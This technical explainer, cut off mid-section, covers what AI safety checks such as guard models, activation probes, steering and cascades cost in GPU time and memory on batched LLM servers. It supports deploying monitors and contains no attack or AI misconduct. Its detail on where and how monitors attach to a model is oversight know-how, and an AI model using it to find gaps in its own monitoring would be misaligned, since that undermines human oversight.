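# Measuring what AI safety checks cost when a model is served at scale

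## How models are served and where a safety check adds cost

Companies that offer a large language model to the public usually run other software alongside it to detect or prevent harmful output. Some run a second model that reads the conversation and classifies it. Others run a small classifier on the main model's activations, the arrays of numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next, or change those activations while the model writes. Any such addition is a safety intervention. It uses time and memory on expensive hardware, and whoever decides whether to switch it on will want to know how much it uses.

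The overhead of a safety check depends on how busy the server is. A public service processes many conversations together on each graphics processor (GPU), so a check on one user's text can slow another user's reply. Developers often measure overhead with a single-stream test, which sends one request at a time. Some overhead that looks large in this test shrinks under load, while some is too small to detect until the server fills up.

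### One request, from the queue to the reply

*Inside vLLM* (Gordic) traces a request through vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. The program splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts the request in a waiting queue. In each step that follows, a scheduler picks the requests to process, the GPU runs them through the model in one forward pass, and the program appends the new tokens to their replies and checks whether any reply has ended.

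A request begins with prefill, in which the model processes all the prompt's tokens together and produces the first token of the reply. For each token, the model also computes keys and values, which are vectors that the attention mechanism uses when processing later tokens. The server stores them in GPU memory as the KV cache so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Prefill requires so much arithmetic that, except for short prompts, the GPU's arithmetic speed determines how long it takes. Servers often split a long prompt into chunks and process them over several steps so that it doesn't delay other users' requests.

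Decode comes next, and each step adds one token to the reply. To compute that token, the GPU must read all the model's weights and the request's KV cache from memory. It does little arithmetic per byte read (low arithmetic intensity), so memory bandwidth limits decode speed. When a new token is due every 100 milliseconds, the GPU's compute units are idle for over 90% of each step, according to *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026).

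Batching uses the idle units. One reading of the weights can serve many requests, so the server decodes them together and each gets one new token per step. Up to a certain batch size, a step takes hardly longer than for a single request. Beyond that size, arithmetic becomes the limit, and the step time grows roughly in proportion to the batch. Gordic's version of this argument assumes short texts. With long conversations the change is less clear-cut, because the GPU must also read a separate KV cache for each one.

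Replies differ in length, so a fixed batch would develop gaps as the short ones finished. Continuous batching avoids this by letting requests join and leave at every step. The server lays the tokens of all current requests end to end, so the activations at each layer form a table with one row per token. A chunk of a prompt may fill hundreds of rows, while a request in decode fills one. The layout changes from step to step. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), which describes software for running monitors on live traffic, explains that any tool that reads activations therefore has to work out at each step which row belongs to which user.

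GPU memory limits the size of the KV cache and therefore, as *ServeCast* (2026) notes, the number of requests it can hold at once. vLLM divides the cache into blocks, by default of 16 tokens each, and assigns more blocks to a request as its text grows. When the free blocks run out, new requests wait in the queue. The scheduler may also evict a running request of low priority, whose cache the GPU must later recompute. The user usually receives the reply as a stream of tokens, and when the reply ends, the server frees the request's blocks.

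Two common optimisations change this path. One is prefix caching. Many prompts begin with the same text, because an operator's standing instructions may open every conversation and each turn of a chat repeats the turns before it. When the server has already processed the start of a prompt, it reuses the stored KV blocks and runs prefill only on the rest. This does not shorten decode. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, OpenAI and Anthropic use prefix caching in their public services, as do most open-source serving programs.

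Speculative decoding speeds up the decode phase. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass. It accepts proposals from left to right until the first rejection, under a rule that leaves the distribution of its output unchanged. If the draft model proposes *k* tokens, one pass of the large model can yield up to *k* + 1. The method does more arithmetic in exchange for fewer memory reads, so it works best on a server with spare computing capacity.

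### Latency, throughput and capacity

Time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of output. It covers the wait in the queue as well as the prefill, and on a busy server the wait can be the longer of the two, as Gaikwad (2026) points out in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Time per output token (TPOT) describes the remainder of the reply:

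TPOT = (total time − TTFT) / (number of output tokens − 1)

Many tools report inter-token latency instead of time per output token (TPOT). NVIDIA treats the two terms as synonyms, while Gaikwad uses inter-token latency only for each separate gap between tokens. The difference matters because TPOT is an average, which can hide a stall. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) describes two servers with the same TPOT, one of which delivers tokens evenly and the other in bursts with long pauses.

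They also warn against dividing a request's total time by the length of its reply. Suppose two requests each wait 10 seconds in the queue and then receive a token every 20 milliseconds. If one reply has 10 tokens and the other has 1,000, the results are 1.02 and 0.03 seconds per token, although both users waited equally long for their replies to start. In long replies, this measure would likewise hide the delay from a safety check that runs before the reply starts.

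Throughput is the number of tokens, or of requests, that the server completes per second across all users. For a steady batch in decode, Liang, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-to-Grid*, give the relation

throughput = batch size / time between tokens

Throughput and the time between tokens both rise with batch size, so an operator who fills batches to raise throughput also slows each user's reply. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) explains that throughput alone is not enough because it can peak at loads where the latency is unacceptable.

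The more useful figure is capacity at a latency target, which is the highest request rate a system sustains while meeting stated limits on TTFT and TPOT. For one large open model, the industry benchmark MLPerf sets a 99th-percentile TTFT of at most 2 seconds and a TPOT of at most 15 milliseconds for interactive use, and limits of 3 seconds and 80 milliseconds for ordinary server use (MLCommons, 2026). Capacity is also the figure most directly tied to money. *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation* (2025), which calls it goodput, observes that higher capacity on the same hardware lowers the cost of each query. Others use goodput for the rate of satisfactory requests at any given load, so the definition is worth checking before comparing two figures.

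Results also depend on which parts of the system the tester included. Gaikwad distinguishes the model engine, which excludes safety filtering, from the application gateway, which adds safety filtering, authentication, rate limits and request handling. A developer who subtracts the engine measurement from the gateway measurement will overstate the overhead of safety filtering, because the difference also includes the other three functions.

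### Where each intervention attaches

A guard model is separate from the served model and classifies the text of prompts or replies as allowed or not. It needs its own prefill. The operator can run it before the request enters the queue, alongside the main model, or on the reply before delivery. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard at Anthropic that checks the prompt first and then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the main model produces them.

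An activation monitor, or probe, is a small classifier attached inside the forward pass. It takes as input the activations at a chosen layer, perhaps for only the last token of the prompt or for every token of the reply. The served model has already computed these activations, which is why probes can add so little computation. The operator has to choose whether generation waits for the probe's result. In Khatri's software, a probe can run in the background without delaying any requests, or on the generation path, where it can stop a reply early. If vLLM has to pause for a probe on the generation path, every request in the batch pauses.

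Steering also runs inside the forward pass, but it changes the activations, usually by adding a fixed vector at one or more layers while the model generates. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a plug-in that supports both steering and monitoring in vLLM.

In a cascade, a check that uses little compute reads all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a check that uses more. The first check can be allowed to raise many false alarms, because an alarm triggers the second check rather than a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues use a probe in the first stage and combine a probe with a guard model in the second. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to object detection in images, where a first layer that used little compute discarded most of the negatives.

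### Five kinds of cost

MLCommons requires a single-stream test for small models on edge devices, where it is appropriate because such devices may well serve one person at a time. On a shared server, the same test can overstate or understate an intervention's overhead. The size of the error depends on which of five kinds of overhead the intervention adds.

A safety check that starts an extra program on the GPU adds a fixed minimum time to each decode step, whether the batch holds one row or a hundred. Every user's TPOT rises by that amount. A single-stream test shows this delay clearly but tends to overstate it as a percentage, because steps take longer on a loaded server and the same fraction of a millisecond is a smaller share of them. The overstatement is slight while the batch is small enough for the step time to stay nearly flat.

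Some checks add work for each token, or each row of the batch. A probe that scores every generated token does 64 times as much work for 64 requests as for one. Khatri estimates the overhead of probes on the generation path by multiplying the number of matching positions by the time to copy out one activation and score it. A single-stream test hides most of this overhead because it has only one row per decode step, and if the work runs on the GPU, idle compute units may absorb it. On a full server, those units are already in use.

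Some checks add work to each request, and the standard example is a guard model that reads each prompt once. If the main model waits for the guard's verdict, a single-stream test shows the added delay in time to first token (TTFT). The test doesn't show how much capacity the guard uses, because with only one request in the system, the guard never queues or takes GPU time from other requests. If the guard runs in parallel with the main model, the test may show no overhead, even when the guard occupies a second GPU.

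Serving programs reserve nearly all free GPU memory for the KV cache, so any memory a safety check uses lowers the largest possible batch. A guard model on the same GPU needs room for its weights, and a monitor may need room for activations until something reads them. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, calculates that activations from four layers of an 8-billion-parameter model take 268 megabytes for a text of 8,000 tokens. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, list this competition for memory among the main obstacles to reading activations in production. A single-stream test doesn't show this effect, because one request rarely comes near to filling the cache.

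Some interventions work only if the operator turns off an optimisation that makes the server fast. A single-stream test can overstate or understate the resulting slowdown, depending on which optimisation is lost. For example, CUDA graphs are recorded sequences of GPU operations that the server replays as a unit. Replay bypasses the ordinary Python code through which many tools read activations, so those tools need the slower eager mode. Losing CUDA graphs mainly adds a fixed amount of time to each step, and a single-stream test tends to exaggerate this slowdown.

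Prefix caching conflicts with monitors for a different reason, which is that the model does not recompute cached tokens and so produces no activations for them. An issue report for the related program vLLM-Omni, listed on Good First Issue, describes a prompt for which the server returned 57 rows of activations without the cache and only 25 with it. The missing 32 rows match two full cache blocks. A developer who needs every row may switch the cache off and lose its speedup. Whether a test shows that loss depends more on its prompts than on its load. AWS's *Benchmark prefix caching with gpt-oss on vLLM on Neuron* points out that caching helps little when prompts rarely share a beginning. A test with unrelated prompts therefore hides the loss, while one that repeats the same long prompt exaggerates it.

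A safety check can also prevent the use of speculative decoding. The activation-extraction feature that Schmitt-Ulms describes runs through vLLM's speculative-decoding path with a dummy draft model, which presumably leaves no place for a real one. Testing with one request at a time overstates the resulting slowdown, possibly by a lot, because speculative decoding helps most when batches are small. *AgentSpec* (2026) reports the largest speed-up at a maximum batch size of one, and plain decoding was faster above 32. *JS²* (2026) reports the same decline on two types of GPU. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Speculative Decoding* that earlier research on the technique relied on unrealistically small batches.

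Testing monitors on one request at a time can mislead a developer about which one will slow a busy server less. Suppose, as an invented example, that a decode step takes 10 milliseconds with one request and 20 with 64. Monitor A adds 2 milliseconds to every step, whatever the batch size. Monitor B adds 0.1 milliseconds per request in the batch, and neither overlaps with the model's own work. With one request, A lengthens the step by 20% and B by 1%, so most developers would choose B. With 64 requests, A lengthens the step to 22 milliseconds (10%) and B to 26.4 milliseconds (32%). Throughput falls from 3,200 tokens per second to about 2,910 with A and 2,420 with B. If the operator has promised a time per output token (TPOT) of at most 25 milliseconds, the server can still run the full batch with A, but with B it has to reject some requests or keep them waiting.

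## Estimating the cost from arithmetic and memory traffic

A developer can estimate the overhead of a safety check before building it, using the sizes of the models, the lengths of the texts and two figures from the GPU's specification sheet. The estimate covers only arithmetic and memory traffic, so it misses other delays. The developer can still use it to distinguish an overhead of 0.1% from one of 10%, and to predict whether the percentage will rise or fall as the server handles more requests at once.

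### The roofline model

The roofline model treats a GPU as a machine with two speed limits: the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second, and the number of bytes it can move per second between its memory and its processing cores. Any piece of work therefore has two minimum times:

arithmetic time = operations / peak operations per second

memory time = bytes moved / memory bandwidth

The work takes the longer of the two times if the GPU overlaps arithmetic and memory traffic perfectly, and their sum if it cannot overlap them at all. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook from Google DeepMind, notes that the sum is at most twice the longer time. It uses the longer time for its estimates because real programs can usually come close to full overlap.

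Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations performed per byte moved. The GPU's balance point is its peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth limits work whose intensity is below the balance point, and arithmetic speed limits work above it.

NVIDIA (2024) lists the H100, a GPU used in many published measurements, with a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) in BF16, a format that takes two bytes per number. According to a footnote in the datasheet, that peak assumes sparsity, a feature that skips weights equal to zero, and is half as high without it. An ordinary model lacks the required pattern of zeros, so its usable peak is about 989 TFLOP/s and the balance point is 989 / 3.35, or about 295 operations per byte. Anyone who uses the sparse peak instead gets 591 and will expect spare arithmetic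 capacity at batch sizes where the GPU has none.

### Batching helps the linear layers but not attention

Most of a model's weights are in its linear layers, which multiply a table of activations by a table of weights. Suppose the activations have B rows and D columns, and the layer turns each row into F numbers. The multiplication takes 2BDF operations, because every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per row. In BF16, the GPU reads 2BD bytes of activations and 2DF bytes of weights, and writes 2BF bytes of results. The intensity is therefore

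2BDF / (2BD + 2DF + 2BF) = BDF / (BD + DF + BF)

When B is much smaller than D and F, the weights account for most of the traffic and the intensity is roughly B. In decode, each request contributes one row, so B is the batch size. A server with one request does about one operation per byte on hardware that could do 295. With 64 requests, the arithmetic takes about a fifth as long as reading the weights. The two times are equal at a batch size of about 295. Small layers require a somewhat larger batch, and the exact formula gives 345 when D and F are both 4,096.

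In prefill, the rows are the tokens of the prompt. A 1,000-token prompt exceeds the threshold even when it is the only request in the batch. A long text that a guard model reads in one pass also exceeds it, so the guard mainly uses arithmetic, while the model it protects mainly uses memory bandwidth.

In attention, the GPU reads a separate KV cache for each request, so a larger batch adds memory traffic as well as computation. For example, each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 query heads, which look up information in earlier tokens. It has only 8 key-value heads, so four query heads share each set of keys and values. For every earlier token, a key-value head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, which together take 512 bytes in BF16. Each of the four query heads does 256 operations to compare its query with the key and another 256 to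 add in the value. That makes 2,048 operations for 512 bytes, or an intensity of 4 operations per byte. A longer text or a larger batch multiplies the operations and the bytes by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 4.

*SLIM* (Recasens, Agullo et al., 2026) measured almost exactly this value on Mistral-7B, which has the same four-to-one arrangement of heads. The intensity stayed between 3.79 and 3.97 as the batch grew from 4 requests to 258 and, in separate runs, as the prompt or the reply grew from 256 tokens to 16,384. At the largest batch, attention used 92% of the memory bandwidth but did fewer than 6 trillion operations per second, under 1% of the GPU's peak.

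Attention adds more to the cost when conversations are longer. Across its 32 layers, Llama-3.1-8B's cache takes 131,072 bytes per token. A conversation of 1,150 tokens therefore takes 151 megabytes, and about 106 such conversations hold as much data as the model's 16 gigabytes of weights. About 12 conversations of 10,000 tokens hold the same amount. A server full of long conversations can therefore use all its memory bandwidth while much of its arithmetic capacity is idle.

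### Smaller number formats, sparse models and newer GPUs

Storing the weights in FP8, which takes one byte per number, halves the time needed to read them, from 4.8 to 2.4 milliseconds for an 8B model on an H100. If the GPU also does its arithmetic in FP8, both the peak speed and the intensity double, so the linear layers still reach the arithmetic limit at 295 tokens per step, the figure *How fast can an LLM go?* also gives. If the server stores the weights in one byte but multiplies in BF16, only the intensity doubles, and the threshold falls to about 148. Either way, decode steps get shorter at small batch sizes, so a fixed delay is a larger share of each step. A check that delays each step by half a millisecond adds about 10% to the weight-reading time in BF16 and 21% in FP8.

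A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its layers into blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026) bounds the step time of such a model by using the active parameters for arithmetic and the total parameters for memory. DeepSeek V3 has about 37 billion active parameters out of roughly 700 billion, so its intensity per request is about one nineteenth of a dense model's. On H100s, its threshold would be near 5,600 tokens per step instead of 295. Spreading the model over many GPUs doesn't change the threshold, because extra GPUs add arithmetic speed and bandwidth in equal proportion.

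Very small batches are an exception, because a step reads only the experts that its tokens use. Kong, Shavit and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, estimate the share of experts in use as

1 − (1 − m/M)^T

where each of T tokens picks m of the M experts at random. If a model picks 8 of 128 experts, one token uses 6% of them, 16 tokens use 64%, and 64 tokens use 98%. In a single-stream test, such a model is therefore much faster per step than it will ever be under load. A fixed delay from a safety check looks correspondingly bad.

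Newer GPUs have not all moved the threshold in the same direction. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* lists the GPU's memory bandwidth as 8 terabytes per second and its peak arithmetic rates, without sparsity, as 2,250 TFLOP/s in BF16, 4,500 in FP8 and 9,000 in four-bit FP4. For a Rubin GPU, the next generation, NVIDIA lists 19.2 terabytes per second and 4,000, 17,500 and 35,000 TFLOP/s in the same three formats. The table shows the resulting thresholds when the weights and the arithmetic use the same format.

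| GPU | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Threshold in BF16 (tokens per step) | Threshold in FP8 | Threshold in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.35 | 295 | 295 | not supported |
| B200 | 8 | 281 | 281 | 281 |
| Rubin | 19.2 | 208 | 456 | 456 |

On a separate page about eight-GPU systems, NVIDIA lists a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second for Rubin, a preliminary figure that it says is subject to change. At that bandwidth, the thresholds would be about 182 in BF16 and 398 in the smaller formats.

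Rubin's arithmetic is almost nine times as fast in FP4 as in BF16, compared with four times as fast on the B200. If an operator converts the main model to FP4 but leaves the guard model in BF16, the guard will take a much larger share of the GPU's time than its size suggests.

### A straight line for the step time

Every decode step has to read the weights once, and each request adds a KV cache to read. A straight line is therefore a reasonable model of the step time:

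T(B) = a + bB

Here a is the time a step takes regardless of how many requests it serves, and b is the time each request adds. Schreiber, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha, likewise divides a decode step of Llama 3.1 70B into a fixed minimum for the weights and a variable part for the cache. A developer can find a and b by timing steps at several batch sizes. The texts should stay the same length throughout, because b grows with length.

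Suppose a safety intervention adds Δa to every step and Δb for every request in the batch. Its relative overhead is

r(B) = (Δa + ΔbB) / (a + bB)

which is a weighted average of two ratios:

r(B) = w × (Δa/a) + (1 − w) × (Δb/b), where w = a / (a + bB)

The weight w is the fixed part's share of the original step. With one request, w is usually close to 1, so a single-stream test mostly measures Δa/a. As the batch grows, w falls and the overhead moves towards Δb/b. If Δb/b is greater than Δa/a, the overhead rises with load, and a test at B = 1 understates the overhead at larger batches. If Δb/b is smaller, the test overstates it.

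For Monitor B in the earlier invented example, Δa is 0, Δb is 0.1 milliseconds and b is about 0.16 milliseconds, so Δb/b is 63%. Its overhead is 32% at a batch size of 64 and would approach 63% if the batch could grow without limit.

The line also gives the throughput of a server in decode, B / (a + bB) tokens per unit of time, which rises with batch size towards a ceiling of 1/b. A fixed delay Δa lowers throughput at any given batch size but leaves the ceiling unchanged, so an operator with spare memory and a loose latency target can recover some of the loss by running larger batches. Work that grows with batch size lowers the ceiling to 1 / (b + Δb).

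These estimates add the check's time to the model's time, but the true overhead would be smaller if a guard could do its arithmetic while the main model waits for memory. *Analysis of Multi-Client Inference Techniques for Vision-Language-Action Models* (de Lasa, Mofayezi and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of overlap on models that control robots, running a stage that mostly uses arithmetic alongside one that mostly uses memory bandwidth on the same GPU. Throughput rose by only 2% to 23% over running the stages one after the other, because large matrix multiplications occupied most of the processors and blocked the other stage's short programs. Reserving some processors for each stage slowed the multiplications themselves, in one model to almost four times their usual duration. Language-model servers may do better, but a cautious estimate should assume no overlap until a load test shows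 some.

### How closely such models match real servers

Kong and colleagues fitted a similar line to the total latency of a request, L = C1 + B × C2. An operator does not choose the batch size directly, so they replaced it using Little's law, which states that the average number of requests in a stable system equals the arrival rate R times the average time each one spends there. Substituting R × L for B gives

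L = C1 / (1 − R × C2)

They tested the formula on vLLM with models of 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, mostly on A100s, the generation before the H100. For each combination of prompt and reply length, they started with one request at a time and raised the rate until just before the server had to evict requests. Dense models' latencies closely followed the predicted curve. On an H100, a version of the formula with extra terms for speculative decoding reached an R² of 0.992 to 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit. Mixture-of-experts models were faster than predicted at low load, as expected when a smaller share of their experts is in use. Adding that share to the formula raised the R² for one of these models from 0.830 to 0.976 over the lower half of the request rates.

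Under this formula, a safety check that raises C2, the part that grows with load, increases latency more when the server is busier. Suppose a check raises C2 by 5%. Latency rises by about 1% when R × C2 is 0.2, but by 25% when R × C2 is 0.8, because the denominator falls from 0.20 to 0.16. The highest rate the server could sustain falls by about 5% in both cases. Two developers who measure the same check at different loads can therefore correctly report very different slowdowns. The formula no longer applies near the point where evictions begin, and Kong and colleagues left that region out of their fits.

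A formula that fits measured servers well may still predict new ones poorly. Kong and colleagues also predicted the costs that grow with load for text lengths they had left out of the fit. For models of 8 billion parameters or more, the R² stayed above 0.96. For the 0.6B and 1.7B models, it was between 0.41 and 0.77 with one combination of lengths left out. Guard models are often about this small, so a formula that works well for the main model may predict its guard's costs poorly.

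Recasens and colleagues tested a more detailed model, which calculates the memory traffic of attention explicitly and takes a few constants from a short series of measurements. Its average error in predicting throughput was 0.7% for longer prompts than those in the calibration, 5.6% for longer replies, 15.1% for new batch sizes and 24.3% for a larger model. Because a probe may add less than 1%, these errors are far too large for estimating a check's overhead by subtracting predicted throughput with the check from predicted throughput without it. Calculating the check's time directly and dividing it by the server's predicted time is safer. If the server's time is wrong by 20%, an estimated overhead of 1% becomes roughly 0.8% or 1.25%, which rarely changes the decision.

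In the same experiments, attention caused Mistral-7B's throughput to level off at batches above about 64, far below the threshold at which arithmetic would limit the linear layers. During decode the GPU used about 80% of its memory bandwidth on average, with peaks near 100%, while its matrix multiplication units were active less than 30% of the time. The H100s in this study had a bandwidth of only 1.62 terabytes per second, about half the usual figure, so their balance point was near 610. The exact batch size at which throughput levels off is therefore not a reliable guide for other machines, and it also depends on text length.

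Recasens and colleagues also found that attention doesn't reach full memory bandwidth at small batch sizes. It used 28% of the bandwidth with 4 requests of 512 tokens and 68% with 34 such requests. A roofline estimate that assumes full bandwidth therefore overstates how fast a lightly loaded server runs.

### A worked example: a 1B guard beside an 8B model

Consider an 8B model on one H100. Each request has a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 300. When the reply is complete, a guard model with 1 billion parameters reads all 1,300 tokens in one pass and gives its verdict without writing any text. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

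- Both models use BF16, so their weights take 16 and 2 gigabytes.
- The main model has the KV cache of Llama-3.1-8B, 131,072 bytes per token.
- Prefill and the guard's pass run at half of the GPU's peak arithmetic speed, or 494.5 TFLOP/s.
- Decode reads memory at the full 3.35 terabytes per second, and its arithmetic overlaps completely with the reading.
- Prefill produces the first token of the reply, which leaves 299 decode steps with an average context of 1,150 tokens.
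- The guard shares the GPU with the main model, and their work does not overlap.
- Each token takes two operations per parameter, and the small extra arithmetic of attention is left out.
- There is no prefix caching or speculative decoding, and no time goes to launching programs, scheduling or waiting in a queue.

The guard does 2 × 1 billion × 1,300 = 2.6 trillion operations and takes 5.3 milliseconds. The main model's prefill does 2 × 8 billion × 1,000 = 16 trillion operations and takes 32.4 milliseconds. Neither figure depends on the batch size.

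Memory bandwidth limits decode. Reading the weights takes 16 / 3,350 seconds, or 4.78 milliseconds, per step, and reading one request's cache takes 0.045 milliseconds. A step with one request therefore takes 4.82 milliseconds, and 299 steps take 1,442 milliseconds. A step with 64 requests takes 7.66 milliseconds, but each request's share of GPU time over the whole reply is only 36 milliseconds. The arithmetic in a 64-request step would take about 2 milliseconds at half of peak throughput, so memory bandwidth is still the limit.

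| Batch size | Decode per request (ms) | Prefill (ms) | Main model in total (ms) | Guard (ms) | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,442 | 32.4 | 1,474 | 5.3 | 0.36% |
| 8 | 192 | 32.4 | 224 | 5.3 | 2.3% |
| 64 | 35.8 | 32.4 | 68.1 | 5.3 | 7.7% |
| 256 | 19.0 | 32.4 | 51.4 | 5.3 | 10.2% |

The guard takes the same 5.3 milliseconds in every row. Its share rises more than twentyfold between a batch of 1 and a batch of 64 because batching greatly reduces the GPU time the main model needs to decode each request. A developer who tests with one request at a time would report an overhead of about 0.4%, while an operator with full batches would need about 8% more GPU time.

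The straight-line model gives the same result. In steady operation, each decode step comes with 1/299 of a prefill per request in the batch, so a is 4.78 milliseconds and b is 0.153 milliseconds. The guard adds nothing to a and 0.0176 milliseconds (Δb) to b. Its overhead therefore starts near zero and approaches Δb/b, or 11.5%, as the batch grows.

The overhead estimate depends heavily on the fraction of peak speed each model is assumed to reach. *All About Rooflines* says H100s usually reach 80% to 85% of peak, so half of peak may be pessimistic for long prompts. At 80% for both models, the overhead at a batch of 64 falls to 5.9%. But a small guard that reads one text at a time may not keep a large GPU busy. If it reaches only a quarter of peak while the main model's prefill stays at half, the overhead is 15%.

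Prefix caching would also raise the percentage overhead. If 900 of the main model's 1,000 prompt tokens are cached and the guard has no cache of its own, the main model's total drops to about 39 milliseconds and the overhead rises to more than 13%. Longer replies lower the overhead. With 3,000 output tokens instead of 300, the guard must process 4,000 tokens, but the main model's decode takes so long that the overhead at a batch size of 64 is only 2.9%.

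The estimate depends most on the assumption that the guard reads everything in one pass. Suppose instead that it reads the prompt in one pass but then checks each output token as the main model produces it, one user at a time. Each check must read the guard's 2 gigabytes of weights, which takes 0.6 milliseconds. Reading the prompt and making 300 checks takes 183 milliseconds, more than two and a half times the main model's time per request at a batch size of 64. If the guard batches its checks across the 64 users, one read of the weights covers all of them, and the overhead drops back to about 10%, not counting the guard's own KV cache.

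Besides GPU time, the guard uses memory. Its weights take up as much as the caches of about 12 full-length conversations, which matters once the server is short of cache space. If the operator has the guard approve the prompt before prefill starts, checking its 1,000 tokens takes 4 milliseconds, which lengthens an unloaded server's time to first token by about 12%.

### What a count of operations leaves out

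Developers often ignore memory traffic and compare interventions by operation count alone. In the worked example, the guard has one eighth of the main model's parameters and reads nearly the same number of tokens, so it does about one eighth as many operations per request. Counting only operations would therefore put the overhead at 12.5% at every batch size, whether the guard reads the text in one pass or checks each token separately. With memory traffic included, the estimate ranges from 0.36% to 10.2% for a guard that reads the text in one pass and reaches about 270% for the one that checks each token separately.

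Cunningham and colleagues count operations to argue that probes add little computation. They consider a linear probe that reads the activations of every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so with L layers of width d it needs 2Ld operations per token. They take L as 46 and d as 4,096, which gives about 377,000 operations. Gemma 3 4B, which stands in for a small guard model, needs about 8 billion operations per token. They conclude that the probe's extra computation per token is "effectively zero".

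The layer count and width look wrong for Gemma 3 27B, which should have 62 layers and a width of 5,376. With those dimensions, the probe needs about 667,000 operations per token, and the small guard needs 12,000 times as many instead of 21,000 times. The argument still holds after a correction of this size, but anyone reusing the figure should take the dimensions from the model's configuration file.

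A larger problem is that neither number converts directly into time. Eight billion operations take about 8 microseconds at the H100's peak speed, which a guard could approach if it reads many tokens together. If it reads a single token, the GPU has to fetch all 8 gigabytes of the guard's weights, and the same operations take 2.4 milliseconds, about 300 times as long. The count also omits the arithmetic of attention, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. The formula of Recasens and colleagues puts attention at about 3% of the prefill arithmetic for a 1,000-token prompt on the 8B model in the worked example. Attention arithmetic grows with the square of the prompt's length, and at around 30,000 tokens it equals the rest of the prefill arithmetic.

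For the probe, counting bytes is more informative than counting operations. A probe performs only about half an operation per byte it reads for a single token, and about one even in a large batch, so memory traffic limits it at any load. With Cunningham and colleagues' dimensions, the activations of one token take 377 kilobytes. The GPU needs about 7 microseconds to read the activations for a batch of 64, compared with 16 milliseconds for the weights of a 27B model. The probe therefore also adds less than 0.1% by this measure, provided that the activations stay in the GPU's memory until the probe reads them.

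Both counts support the claim that a linear probe adds almost no arithmetic or memory traffic, but they don't show that it adds almost no time. At the H100's peak speed, 377,000 operations would take 0.4 nanoseconds, and no GPU program can start and finish that quickly. The time a probe adds depends mostly on how many extra programs the server launches, whether it copies activations to another processor, and whether the next decode step has to wait for the result.

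## Kernel launches, CUDA graphs and other fixed costs per step

A GPU runs separate programs called kernels, and the server's CPU starts each one. Starting a kernel takes microseconds even when it has almost nothing to do, so the way a developer attaches a probe can affect speed much more than the probe's own arithmetic. Some methods make the GPU wait for the CPU, and others force the server to stop using CUDA graphs, which slows every request.

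### How long a launch takes

Most served models run in PyTorch, a Python library. Each operation passes through Python code and then through a dispatcher that selects a kernel. The CPU then calls the GPU's driver, which sends the launch command to the GPU over PCIe, the connection between them. A reply in an NVIDIA forum thread, *Successive kernels switch latency*, attributes most of the delay after the driver call to PCIe and the rest to software, which runs faster on a CPU with better single-core performance.

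Published launch times differ because they cover different parts of this path. *TaxBreak* (Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) timed an empty kernel from the driver call to its start on the GPU, which took about 4.7 microseconds on an H100 and 4.5 on an H200. With the Python and dispatch work included, the CPU spent about 13.7 microseconds per kernel on GPT-2, a small older model. Hazy Research's *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (2025) instead reports the time an H100 loses to each launch of a dummy kernel, which is about 2.1 microseconds normally and 1.3 inside a CUDA graph. The GPU loses less time than the CPU spends because the CPU can queue kernels in advance.

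Launch times add up because a model runs many kernels in each forward pass. In Vellaisamy and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.2-1B launched about 850 kernels per forward pass without CUDA graphs. For a single request on the H200, the CPU spent about 10 milliseconds per decode step on launches, while the GPU's own work took about 3 milliseconds.

A CUDA graph removes most of the CPU overhead in each step. According to *CoRun* (2026), the graph stores the sequence of kernels with their memory addresses and launch settings, and the CPU starts the whole sequence with one launch. These details must stay fixed, so the server records graphs for several batch sizes and pads a smaller batch up to the nearest one. This works well in decode, where each request adds one row to the batch. Prompts vary much more in length, so servers commonly run prefill without graphs.

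### The share of a decode step

Llama-3.1-8B takes about 7 milliseconds per output token on a lightly loaded H100 running vLLM, according to Yu and colleagues. The table compares the time that several additions take with a step of that length and with an assumed 20-millisecond step on a busier server. It is based on 1.3 microseconds per launch inside a graph, 13.7 microseconds per launch from Python, and the assumption that nothing overlaps.

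| Addition to each step | Added time | Share of a 7 ms step | Share of a 20 ms step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kernel inside the graph | 1.3 µs | 0.02% | 0.007% |
| One kernel per layer inside the graph (32 layers) | 42 µs | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| One kernel launched from Python | 13.7 µs | 0.2% | 0.07% |
| One kernel per layer launched from Python | 438 µs | 6.3% | 2.2% |
| One wait for the CPU, at best | 10 µs | 0.14% | 0.05% |
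| One wait that also exposes 1 ms of CPU work | 1,010 µs | 14% | 5% |

These figures exclude the kernel's own running time, usually a few microseconds for a very small kernel. The two figures for a CPU wait are assumptions, chosen to show how widely the overhead can vary. The rows for Python launches also assume that the rest of the model still runs in a CUDA graph, which is not possible with the usual tools for reading activations.

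### Waiting for the CPU

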